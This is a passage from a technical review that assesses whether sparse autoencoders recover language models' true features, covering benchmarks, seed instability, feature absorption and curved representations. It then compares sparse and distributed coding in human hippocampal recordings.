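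In the brain models, the sparse units were neurons. Olshausen and Field's coefficients represented the activity of V1 cells, and a locust's Kenyon cells are real neurons whose sparse firing can save energy and keep memories separate. An SAE's latents exist only in a separate network that researchers add. The language model runs the same way without them, so their sparsity saves it no energy. When the model learns, it changes connections between units that many features share, so the features can still interfere with one another however sparse the latents are. A neuroscientist could likewise train an SAE on recordings from V1 and obtain sparse latents even if the recorded neurons were densely active.

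## Whether sparse autoencoders find the network's own features, 2024 to 2026

Training an SAE produces sparse latents from almost any data, because its objective or architecture limits how many can be active. If a language model has its own direction for "dog", one latent should have that direction and fire for every dog. But a different dictionary might reconstruct the same activations just as well. Sparse latents and accurate reconstruction therefore do not show that the dictionary's atoms are the units the network uses.

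### Recovering features that researchers planted

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial activations from features they had chosen. They trained four types of SAE on them, with settings matched to the data. Three of the four explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

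Reconstruction can succeed with the wrong atoms because errors in direction add little to the reconstruction error. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.84 to a feature accounts for 71% of the feature's squared length. Ten atoms at right angles to one another, each with a similarity of 0.27, together account for 73%.

The fourth type, TopK, did much better, recovering 43% of the features in one version of the test and 99.9% in a simpler version with less variation. The other three were JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs) and Matryoshka (which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each one to reconstruct the input by itself). BatchTopK differs from TopK mainly in letting the number of active latents vary between inputs, so fixing that number for each input probably helped TopK.

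Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to their simplified data, in which features occur independently. That can't be the whole explanation, because TopK also recovered features best when they ran the four types on *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark whose artificial features are correlated and form hierarchies. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest atom was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the others, although all four explained at least 84% of the variance.

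Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard such tests as a minimum standard. If an SAE fails on data made entirely of sparse linear features, it is unlikely to succeed on a real model, where nobody knows whether the features are sparse or linear.

### Partly random dictionaries

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three versions that could learn much less:

1. In the frozen decoder, the atoms stay at random directions and only the rest of the SAE learns.
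2. In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each latent fires stay random.
3. In the soft-frozen decoder, each atom can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They scored these versions on standard tests. For interpretability, a language model uses a latent's description to predict which of 100 passages activate it. For probing, a classifier tries to detect a concept, such as a text's language, from a single latent. For editing, the researchers transfer some latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

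The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, trained halfway through Google's Gemma-2-2B. Guessing would score 0.50 on probing.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the trained SAE scored 0.90. The best baseline differed from test to test, so no single partly random dictionary matched the trained one on every test. Frozen versions of TopK also came close to the trained version on these activations, even though TopK had succeeded with artificial data.

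Soft-frozen atoms can still align partly with real features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 atoms, but an atom can be useful without reaching a feature. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows at most 0.31. Under that limit, the probing score fell only to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68, so the possibility of partial alignment weakens the result but does not overturn it.

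The other two versions also learn something. If the atoms are frozen, the encoder can still learn to detect a concept, and probing requires only that. The frozen encoder is a harder test. Its score of 0.64 shows how high a score chance can produce, because among tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with almost any concept.

Trained SAEs were nevertheless better on the whole. Across two models, three layers and two architectures, they explained significantly more variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method. This is a fair reading, because a test that a half-random dictionary nearly passes cannot establish whether a trained one works.

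### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Small differences in score may also be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. The audit scored one SAE five times with different random seeds, tracked scores during training, and compared scores with true quality on artificial data.

Two tests that measure the effect of switching off the latents most associated with a concept failed badly. In targeted probe perturbation, switching them off should make a classifier for that concept less accurate without affecting classifiers for other concepts. In spurious correlation removal, it should make a biased classifier less biased. When researchers switched off 500 latents, both scores got worse as the SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. With 50 latents, the average score on targeted probe perturbation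 was 0.094, but the scores of two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful.

The standard probing test with one latent can detect only differences of about 0.035 or more. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the table is slightly smaller, although those scores are averages over three runs. A newer probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, can detect differences of 0.004 and was the most reliable test in the audit, but it still had trouble ranking four variants of one architecture.

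The editing test also gave stable scores, but a stable test can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin could not check the scores against true quality because the test requires a real language model.

### The same data, different latents

If an SAE finds the network's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the atoms and once for the encoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

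By this measure, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,072 latents each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The unshared fraction fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and with nine SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents still appeared in no other. Many of these unshared latents had clear meanings, so a single SAE misses features that another would find. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well.

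Overlap fell with more latents and rose with longer training. It was higher among SAEs with an L1 penalty than among TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found overlaps above 90%.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked whether each latent in the first reappeared in the other 95, counting a similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. This criterion is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

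Switching off a random set of stable latents harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable latents' descriptions and 32% of the stable ones'.

Together, the unstable latents covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Every SAE recovered the other 80. Within the plane, each SAE learned different directions, and a given direction reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Longer training does not eliminate this instability. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share of latents levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

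They also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Some latents still received high interpretability scores, but very few were stable. Stability therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one, which automatic descriptions fail to do. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability alongside reconstruction error.

SAEs need more data to learn stable features than to reconstruct activations well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller samples of Gemma-2-2B activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference's, but only 2% of the latents matched, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. They proved that SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples approach the same dictionary as the data grow,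 if there is a single best dictionary and training finds it.

A latent that appears in every training run may still not be one of the network's features, because the training objective could distort every run in the same way.

### Splitting and absorption

One distortion appears when features form a hierarchy. Suppose a network has three directions at right angles, for "animal", "dog" and "poodle". It represents a cat as animal, a beagle as animal + dog, and a poodle as animal + dog + poodle, with each direction at a strength of 1. The obvious dictionary has these three directions as its atoms.

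Another dictionary has one atom for each of the three sums, scaled to length 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the second needs only one latent at a time:

| Input | Obvious dictionary: active latents | L1 penalty | Second dictionary: active latents | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | animal | 1 | animal but not dog | 1 |
| Beagle | animal, dog | 2 | dog but not poodle | 1.41 |
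| Poodle | animal, dog, poodle | 3 | poodle | 1.73 |

Training therefore favours the second dictionary, and a basic encoder can produce its code. The first latent only has to compute ReLU(animal − dog). A reader of the passages that activate this latent would see cats, horses and fish, and might label it "animal" without noticing that it never activates for dogs. This is called feature absorption, because the more specific latents have absorbed the "animal" direction. In the closely related case of feature splitting, several specific latents in a larger dictionary, such as "dog", "cat" and "horse", replace a general latent in a smaller one, such as "animal".

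In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered absorption by comparing latents with supervised probes, simple classifiers trained on labelled activations. For each letter of the alphabet, they trained a probe on activations from Gemma-2-2B to detect words that begin with that letter. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs they tested had latents that matched the probes' average accuracy. In SAEs with few active latents, the letter latents tended to be right when they fired but to miss many words.

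One latent seemed to represent "starts with S" but did not fire on "short", while a latent for the word "short" did. The "short" latent's atom contained a small component of the probe's "starts with S" direction, and the latent fired strongly enough to supply about as much of that direction as the S latent would have. Switching off the "short" latent made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the S component from its atom.

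The probe classified "short" correctly, so the network did represent its first letter in the usual direction, and the gap was in the SAE. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They call the problem an illusion of interpretability, since reading the passages that activate a latent does not reveal such gaps.

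Simpler methods have also mostly outperformed SAEs in practical tasks, including Google DeepMind's tests on harmful requests. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues reported in *AxBench* that simple baselines were better at steering. However, a probe has the advantage of being trained with labels, and it can find any linearly available information, whether or not the network uses it, so its success does not show that it has found one of the network's features. The comparison counts most against an SAE latent used as a detector, because a latent that misses "short" might in another setting miss deception.

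### Optimal dictionaries cannot keep a hierarchy

Absorption might seem to be a training problem that better optimisation would fix. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves the opposite for dictionary learning with an L1 penalty and nonnegative coefficients. Take two latents with activities z₁ and z₂, let m be the average of z₂, and let θ be the angle between their atoms. In an optimal dictionary, −cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest values that

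(z₂ − m) / m

takes on inputs where z₁ is silent.

Two independent sparse features easily satisfy this condition. If z₂ is 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise, m is 0.05 and the expression ranges from −1 to 19, so any angle is allowed. But if z₁ is "dog" and z₂ is "poodle", z₂ is always 0 on inputs without a dog, and the expression is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two atoms must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain separate latents for "dog" and "poodle" if the second fires only when the first does.

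The proof uses only the activations and the objective, so it holds even if the network stores "dog" and "poodle" in separate directions and adds them together, as in the table. The absence of such pairs from an SAE is therefore not evidence that the network lacks hierarchies. On text that resembled the training data, Dorrell found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2. Violations appeared on French, German and computer code, where the SAE was no longer close to optimal.

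Splitting also has no natural end. If an input activates two latents, an extra atom pointing straight at that input would reconstruct it with a smaller penalty. With enough latents, one optimal dictionary has an atom for every data point. We therefore can't infer how many concepts a network has from the number of latents in use.

Dorrell's theorem covers ideal dictionary learning, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Real encoders add further constraints. But absorption also occurs in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, so the preference for fewer active latents seems to matter more than the exact form of that preference.

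### Dense and curved features

The sparsity assumption can also obscure features that are not sparse. In 2025 Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues found latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 that fired on 10% to 50% of tokens. They came in pairs whose atoms pointed in opposite directions, and the pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative activations.

Dorrell's analysis explains the pairs. Suppose a network has one direction for how formal a text is, with positive values for formal text and negative for informal. This quantity is almost never zero, but a latent cannot be negative. The best dictionary has two opposite latents for it, one for each side of the median. Neither fires more than half the time, so a fully dense variable looks like two moderately sparse latents.

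Other features form curves rather than single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied activations from Llama 3.1 8B for concepts with a natural order. The days of the week formed a ring, and years, temperatures and ages lay along smooth curves. When the researchers moved an activation along such a curve, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly, so the model uses these shapes.

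An SAE can represent a ring in many ways. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, seven atoms, one per day, reconstruct them exactly with one latent active at a time. Four atoms pointing up, down, left and right also reconstruct them exactly, with at most two latents active, and the same four atoms work when rotated by any angle. None of these sets is more correct than the others. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their plane, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest it explains why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different atoms.

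In practice, the trained SAEs split each curve among more latents than its dimensions required, with each latent covering one stretch and overlapping its neighbours, much like the units in coarse coding. In the curve for years, some latents followed the last digit and fired every ten years, while others indicated the decade. Reading one of these latents alone would reveal little about the curve's shape, and steering with it can push the activations off the curve into a region that the network does not normally use.

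### Useful without being unique

Newer designs address some of these problems but usually perform worse in other ways. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents were stable in SAEs with an L1 penalty, compared with 52% in TopK SAEs with about as many active latents, but the L1 SAEs explained less variance (83% compared with 89%). Matryoshka SAEs, designed partly to keep general latents intact, were the worst at recovering the planted features of SynthSAEBench in Korznikov and colleagues' runs.

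Pooling has been more successful. Gerasimov and colleagues collected atoms from several SAEs, removed duplicates, kept the ones that reappeared most often and briefly trained a new SAE starting from them. The new SAE was more stable than an ordinary TopK SAE and explained nearly as much variance. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped the latents of a finished SAE by which ones fire together or avoid each other. They found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one they had not looked for, for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard such grouping as a workaround until there are methods that look for shapes directly.

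Experiments that change a latent are stronger evidence than descriptions of it. Replacing Texas latents with California ones changed the capital the model named from Austin to Sacramento, and removing the S component from one atom removed that atom's effect on spelling. These results show that the model uses the information in those directions, but not that the directions are its basic units, because an atom that only partly overlaps with a feature can also change the output, as the soft-frozen dictionary's editing score suggests. Korznikov and colleagues have not tried their baselines on transcoders, the method behind the Texas result.

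Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space instead of a complete and universal list of features. Researchers who want to know why a model gave a particular answer can use a latent to form a hypothesis and an intervention to test it, even if another SAE lacks that latent.

Some researchers hoped to go further by listing all of a model's features and then verifying that it never lies. That would require a complete dictionary whose latents fire whenever their features are present. Seed dependence is evidence that the dictionaries are incomplete, and absorption is evidence that latents sometimes fail to fire when they should.

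### Are the networks' codes sparse?

A sparse autoencoder's sparse latents are no evidence that the network's own code is sparse. Researchers choose how many latents can be active, and the method also produces sparse latents from ring-shaped representations and dense variables.

Comparisons at equal sparseness give better evidence. With 160 active latents, trained atoms explained 85% of the variance in activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, while atoms frozen at random directions explained at most 58%. Most latents for a trained GPT-2 reappeared when the autoencoder was trained again with a different random seed, but those for a GPT-2 with random weights did not. Trained networks therefore have preferred directions that a sparse code can use, and many of these directions do not depend on the autoencoder's seed.

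This supports the claim that much of a language model's activity has a good sparse description, which is weaker than the claim that motivated SAEs. How much of that activity the network builds from sparse features remains an open question. Field faced a similar problem with photographs and solved it by scrambling their phases. The equivalent test would train SAEs on artificial activations with the same correlations as the real ones and no other structure. The gap in reconstruction between real and artificial activations would then measure how much the sparse description depends on the network, though curved features would also widen it.

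## Memories and word meanings in the human hippocampus, 2014 to 2026

Concept cells are the best-known evidence for sparse coding in the human brain. Since 2014, researchers have recorded from the region where these cells are found while patients recognised words, watched a film or listened to stories. Some experiments found very sparse activity, and others found neurons that respond to many unrelated things. One group concluded that the hippocampus uses superposition to represent word meanings. All the recordings, like those of concept cells, come from people with epilepsy.

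### Remembering a word from a list

A concept cell for the Eiffel Tower fires whenever the patient sees the tower, so it does not show whether the patient remembers seeing it ten minutes ago. *Sparse and distributed coding of episodic memory in neurons* (Wixted, Squire and colleagues, 2014) looked for neurons that signal a memory of one event. Nine patients studied lists of 32 words, then saw these words mixed with 32 new ones and rated how sure they were that each was old or new. Each word appeared only once in the test, because showing it again would have created a new memory of the test itself. The researchers therefore could not check that a response was reliable by repeating the stimulus, as studies of concept cells do.

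The recordings covered 220 units in the hippocampus, only 34 of them clearly single neurons. For every unit and word, the spike count between 200 and 1,000 milliseconds after the word appeared was compared with the unit's baseline. If the code for memories were dense, most old words should slightly raise the activity of most units. If it were sparse, a few unit-word pairs should produce strong responses, and the rest should show no difference between old and new words.

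The spike counts fitted the sparse pattern. About 1.6% of the pairings of a unit with an old word (2.8% for single neurons) accounted for the difference in spike counts between old and new words. Even these responses were modest, averaging 4.1 spikes in 0.8 seconds in the single neurons, compared with 2.3 before the word appeared.

In *Coding of episodic memory in the human hippocampus* (2018), Wixted, Goldinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 243 single neurons from 20 patients. The patients saw a stream of words and judged whether each had appeared before. In the left hippocampus, spike counts varied more for repeated words than for new ones, but this difference disappeared when the researchers removed the highest 2.5% of counts. The remaining counts were slightly lower for repeated words, perhaps because strongly active neurons inhibit the others. The right hippocampus showed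 neither effect.

In *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus*, Urgolites, Wixted and colleagues (2022) analyzed 397 hippocampal neurons from a larger group of patients and had to remove only the highest 0.25% of spike counts. These counts came from 112 neurons, which each responded strongly to an average of 1.66 repeated words, out of about 188 tested on a typical neuron. In the same recordings, 38 neurons distinguished old words from new ones regardless of the word. This general signal also appeared in three other brain areas, but the signal for particular words appeared only in the hippocampus.

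Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025), in *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, then analysed another laboratory's recordings of 736 hippocampal neurons from 55 patients, who had studied pictures instead of words. If the code is sparse, spike counts should have a longer upper tail, and so greater skewness, for old (studied) pictures than for new ones. Skewness was 4.17 for old pictures and 3.05 for new ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). The difference from new pictures was significant for old pictures that the patients recognised (4.82), but not for those they had forgotten (2.30).

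The four studies support a sparse signal for single remembered items, but the evidence is weaker than the repeated finding suggests. Skewness depends heavily on a few extreme values, and 0.25% of the counts in Tallman and colleagues' data is only about 180 out of 72,538. The link to memory also differs between studies. In the 2018 study, the spread of spike counts was about the same for repeated words that patients recognised and those they missed, while in the 2025 study the effect appeared only for recognised pictures.

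The percentages are cut-offs for removing extreme counts, so they do not measure how many neurons take part in a memory. The method detects strong responses, and the other neurons could still carry information through small changes in firing rate.

### Objects and a film

Valdez and colleagues (2015), a team that overlapped with Wixted's, found much broader responses to objects. They suspected that showing the same pictures many times makes neurons more selective, so they had patients tell objects apart in a single, more natural viewing session. On average, each of 432 neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala encoded 26% of the objects. This is about 50 times Waydo and colleagues' estimate of 0.54%, which came from pictures of familiar people and things. In the hippocampus, 28% of neurons encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one.

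In another experiment, closer still to ordinary experience, 29 patients watched all 83 minutes of *500 Days of Summer* while researchers recorded 2,286 units in the medial temporal lobe. Only 46 units responded when Summer, one of the main characters, came into view. The researchers then trained a recurrent network to predict from the activity of all the units whether Summer was on screen. It scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leaving out the responsive units made little difference to the score, so the information about Summer was spread over units that did not obviously respond to her.

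The score was low partly because the test was strict. Neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical, and so is the brain activity that goes with them. The network scored 0.99 when the researchers divided the frames at random between training and testing, but only 0.31 when they left gaps of 32 seconds between the two sets.

This is good evidence for a distributed code in the medial temporal lobe, but weaker evidence for one in the hippocampus. With hippocampal units alone, the network scored only 0.09 for Summer, while with amygdala units alone, it came close to the full score. Most of the patients also did not know the film or its actors. Concept cells respond mainly to familiar people, so few of them should be expected to respond to these characters.

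### Word meanings in stories

Language models represent a word by a vector, and several recent studies have looked for something similar in the hippocampus. In *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of neurons while patients listened to stories. Single neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories, but words with similar meanings in context tended to produce similar patterns across all the neurons. This held when similarity of meaning was measured with context-dependent vectors from models such as BERT, but not with word2vec's vectors, which are the same for a word in every context.

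Yan and Hayden (2026), in *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, describe a larger experiment by the same laboratory. Fifteen patients listened to six stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, with 7,346 words in 47 minutes, while the researchers recorded 498 hippocampal neurons. The analysis covered only nouns and produced four main findings:

1. The distances between the neurons' patterns for different words matched the distances between the words' vectors in GPT-2, and the match improved as the researchers included more neurons.
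2. The researchers sorted the population's activity into 13 components. In only one did the words with the highest scores have significantly related meanings. In eight they were no more related than random words, and in four they were less related.
3. Lifetime sparseness averaged 0.37, on a scale where 0 means equal firing to every word and 1 means firing to a single word. Simulated concept cells were much more selective.
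4. A neuron's preferences changed from story to story, but the distances between words partly survived. For nouns that occurred in two stories, the distances in one story had an average correlation of 0.21 with those in the other.

Yan and Hayden conclude that hippocampal neurons are polysemantic and that this supports superposition in the brain. They reason that language suits superposition because it has a huge number of concepts that rarely occur together.

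Neurons might respond to how words sound as well as to what they mean, and *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus* (Puffay, Franch and colleagues, 2026) examines both. But sound probably doesn't explain all of the match with GPT-2. According to Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* (2026), the group also found that bilingual patients' neurons preserve the relations between word meanings across two languages, where words with the same meaning usually sound different.

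### How dense is a score of 0.37?

By the usual formula, a lifetime sparseness of 0.37 corresponds to a Treves–Rolls value of about 0.63. Rolls and Tovee found almost the same value, 0.65, from the raw firing rates of face-selective neurons in macaques. The neurons in Yan and Hayden's study are therefore not unusually dense by this measure.

As Magyar and Collins warned, a neuron with one strong response and many weak ones can have a similar score. So can a neuron that fires at random, regardless of the word. If it averages 1.7 spikes per word and each word occurs once, it scores 0.37, because chance makes some spike counts higher than others. The average score alone therefore cannot distinguish broad tuning from noise or from narrow tuning with background activity.

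Yan and Hayden have other evidence against pure noise. They trained a classifier to separate words along each of 100 dimensions of meaning, and it performed better than chance on words left out of its training. The neurons' scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the average may describe few of them, as Magyar and Collins found for responses to pictures.

The comparison with concept cells depends on how the researchers simulated them. Following Waydo and colleagues, they made cells that responded to between 0.2% and 1% of stimuli. These cells did not reproduce GPT-2's distances between words at any level of sparseness. But a strictly local code could not have done so, because any two words would activate entirely separate cells, making all pairs equally far apart. Real concept cells overlap in their responses to associated people. A simulated population with such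 overlaps would be a fairer comparison and should reproduce at least some of the distances.

### Do the peaks belong to the neurons?

The strongest-looking evidence for polysemantic neurons is a set of maps that show a neuron's response to 50,000 nouns, with several separate peaks. The patients heard only a small fraction of these nouns, so the maps show predictions. The researchers made them in four steps:

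1. They represented each noun by 100 numbers, the first 100 principal components of its GPT-2 vector.
2. With ridge regression, a method that keeps all the weights small but rarely makes any of them zero, they learned to predict each neuron's firing from these numbers.
3. They used the result to predict the neuron's response to all 50,000 nouns.
4. They placed the nouns on a flat map with similar ones close together, and looked for clusters of high predicted responses.

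The vectors for 50,000 nouns cannot all be at right angles in a 100-dimensional space. If their directions were random, each noun would overlap by more than 0.3 with about 60 unrelated nouns. So if a neuron responds only to "violin" and the regression correctly learns the direction for "violin", the model will still predict weaker responses to dozens of unrelated nouns. These false predictions come from superposition in the word vectors.

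*Disentangling Superpositions* (2025) raises this problem for models that predict brain activity from word vectors. Features overlap in the vectors, so different combinations of features can produce the same prediction, and the regression weights do not show which combination drives the response.

A neuron with a single preference can also produce several peaks. If it responds to large things, its map will have peaks among the animals, the vehicles and the landforms. These nouns seem unrelated unless the observer considers size.

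Because their method might favour distributed codes, Yan and Hayden repeated the analysis with a different set of components and a regression that sets most weights to zero. The results did not change. Their simulated concept cells also produced single narrow peaks. Both checks make it less likely that the regression created the peaks, but the second is convincing only if the simulated cells went through the same regression as the real ones.

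Many neurons' preferred nouns were also less similar to each other than nouns picked at random. Yan and Hayden compare this with the evenly spaced firing fields of grid cells, which help animals keep track of their position. The geometry of word vectors might produce the same result. Suppose all noun vectors share a common part of length 1, and each adds its own part at right angles to the common part and to the other nouns' parts, with length 0.5 for typical nouns and 1 for unusual ones. Two typical nouns then have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and two unusual nouns about 0.5. A model neuron with random weights will respond most to unusual nouns, because their own parts are longer, so its preferred nouns will be less similar to each other than random nouns. Comparing the real neurons with such model neurons would test this explanation.

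### From polysemantic neurons to superposition

Even if every neuron were polysemantic, that would not prove superposition, because features rotated relative to the neuron axes can also make neurons polysemantic, in brains as in artificial networks. A sample of 498 neurons cannot show that features outnumber neurons, because nobody knows how many features the whole hippocampus represents.

Neurons do not seem to be in short supply. Waydo and colleagues assumed about a billion neurons in the medial temporal lobes, which is 20,000 for each of the 50,000 nouns. Neurons could run short only if they had to represent the much larger number of possible combinations of words, people, places and times. But neurons might share features for other reasons, such as generalisation, or because their connections are partly random, as in Barak and colleagues' model.

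Researchers could test for superposition. If two unrelated words use overlapping sets of neurons, the words should interfere with each other when they occur close together. A decoder should then make more mistakes about them than about words with separate sets, and sometimes detect a third word that nobody said, like the ghosts in Földiák's codes.

The speed of speech would complicate such a test. In the stories, a new word began every 0.38 seconds on average. Concept cells start to respond about 0.3 seconds after a picture appears, and researchers usually count their spikes until one second has passed. By then, two more words have begun. Some of the spikes counted for one noun may therefore be responses to earlier words, which would make the neuron look less selective and more sensitive to context.

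Context may also have real effects. *Attention is all you need (in the brain)* (2025) proposes that the hippocampus combines its usual response to a word with its responses to the surrounding words, much as a transformer does. In Yan and Hayden's data, a model in which context could change a neuron's preferences predicted firing better than one in which context could only raise or lower firing. About a quarter of the neurons appeared to carry information only in the first model. A response carried over from an earlier word would mainly add to the response to the next word, so carry-over explains this result less well than it explains a general effect of earlier words.

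### Separate neurons for content and context

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) got a different result with pictures in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*. They recorded 3,109 units in the medial temporal lobes of 16 patients. On each trial, a patient read a question such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", saw two pictures in turn and chose the one that fitted the question. The experiment used five questions and four pictures, so the same picture appeared in several contexts.

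The picture had an overall effect on the activity of 597 units, and the question had one on 200. These totals include 73 units that showed both effects. Only 50 units, or 1.6% of all units, responded to particular combinations of picture and question, such as a train when the question was about brightness. In the hippocampus, the share was 2.3%.

With this arrangement, nine groups of neurons can represent all 20 combinations of picture and question. The patient can also apply what they know about a picture to a new question. Separate groups would cause a binding problem if the groups for several pictures and several questions were active together, but each trial had only one question.

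The two kinds of neurons may become linked through learning. During the experiment, question neurons in the hippocampus tended to fire about 40 milliseconds after picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex. This pattern was absent before the experiment and persisted afterwards. The finding is based on 40 pairs of neurons from four patients, so it needs replication.

These findings bear on a disagreement about what concept cells do. Wixted's group thinks that concept cells store general knowledge and that separate, sparse sets of neurons store single events. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think concept cells are the building blocks of memories of single events. On their view, the memory of a dinner could consist of the cells for a friend and the cells for a restaurant firing together, without any cells for that dinner alone. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during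 sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) supports this second view. Patients learned a story about particular people and things, and the neurons for these concepts became active together again while the patients slept.

Bausch and colleagues' results also fit the second view better, but they do not rule out the first. Their patients saw each combination of picture and question about 30 times, whereas Wixted's group looked for traces of a single event. The hippocampus could also contain both kinds of code.

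Story context changed neurons' preferences in Yan and Hayden's experiment, but in this one the question patients were asked hardly changed the neurons' responses to pictures. The two experiments define context differently. The question changed what patients had to do with a picture but not what the picture meant, whereas the words around "bank" or "cell" can determine what the word means.

### Looking for features in neural recordings

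If the brain uses superposition, the methods that find features in language models might also find features in brain recordings. In 2023 David Klindt and colleagues tried a related approach on three published sets of recordings from visual areas, looking for directions in the neurons' combined activity that corresponded to a coherent visual property. As in artificial networks, such directions tended to be easier to interpret than single neurons. The result is compatible with superposition, but it could also be explained by feature axes that are rotated relative to the neurons.

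*Disentangling Superpositions* applies sparse coding to word vectors instead of brain activity. It converts the dense vectors into a larger set of sparse "concept atoms" and predicts brain activity from those. This could make a neuron's preferences easier to read, although the atoms can have the usual problems of learned dictionaries, such as splitting and absorption.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the hippocampal recordings would have too little data, and the shortage of words may matter more than the number of neurons. If ten of 50,000 concepts are active at a time, the compressed-sensing formula K ln(N/K) gives about 85 neurons, well below the 498 recorded, although noise would raise the requirement. But the autoencoder would have to learn its dictionary from 7,346 words. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment with a language model, even 5 million tokens were too few to learn stable latents.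 A much smaller dictionary would need fewer examples, but it could not separate thousands of concepts.

The 498 neurons also come from 15 patients, an average of about 33 each. All the patients heard the same stories, so researchers can align the recordings by story, but not by what each patient was thinking about. A dictionary learned from the pooled data would therefore miss features that depend on personal memories.

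### Why the answers differ

The studies count different things, as the next table shows.

| Material | Source | Units | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar people and things | Waydo and colleagues | 1,425 | Responses five standard deviations above background | 0.54% of things per neuron |
| Repeated words | Urgolites and colleagues | 397 | Spike counts in the highest 0.25% | 1.66 of about 188 words per neuron with such a count |
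| Objects | Valdez and colleagues | 432 | Objects that a neuron encodes | 26% of objects per neuron |
| Film | | 2,286 | Response when Summer appears | 2% of units |
| Four chosen pictures | Bausch and colleagues | 3,109 | Different activity for different pictures | 19% of units |
| Nouns in stories | Yan and Hayden | 498 | Inequality of firing over all words | Lifetime sparseness of 0.37 |

Much of the disagreement could come from these measures. A neuron may respond strongly to very few things and also change its firing slightly for many others. A strict threshold detects only the strong responses, while a decoder or a sparseness score based on firing rates also uses the weak ones. In the film recordings, few units were responsive, but the rest still carried usable information. The same code can therefore be correctly described as sparse or distributed, depending on the measure. The strong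 responses matter most if later neurons have high thresholds, and the weak ones matter if later neurons add up thousands of inputs.

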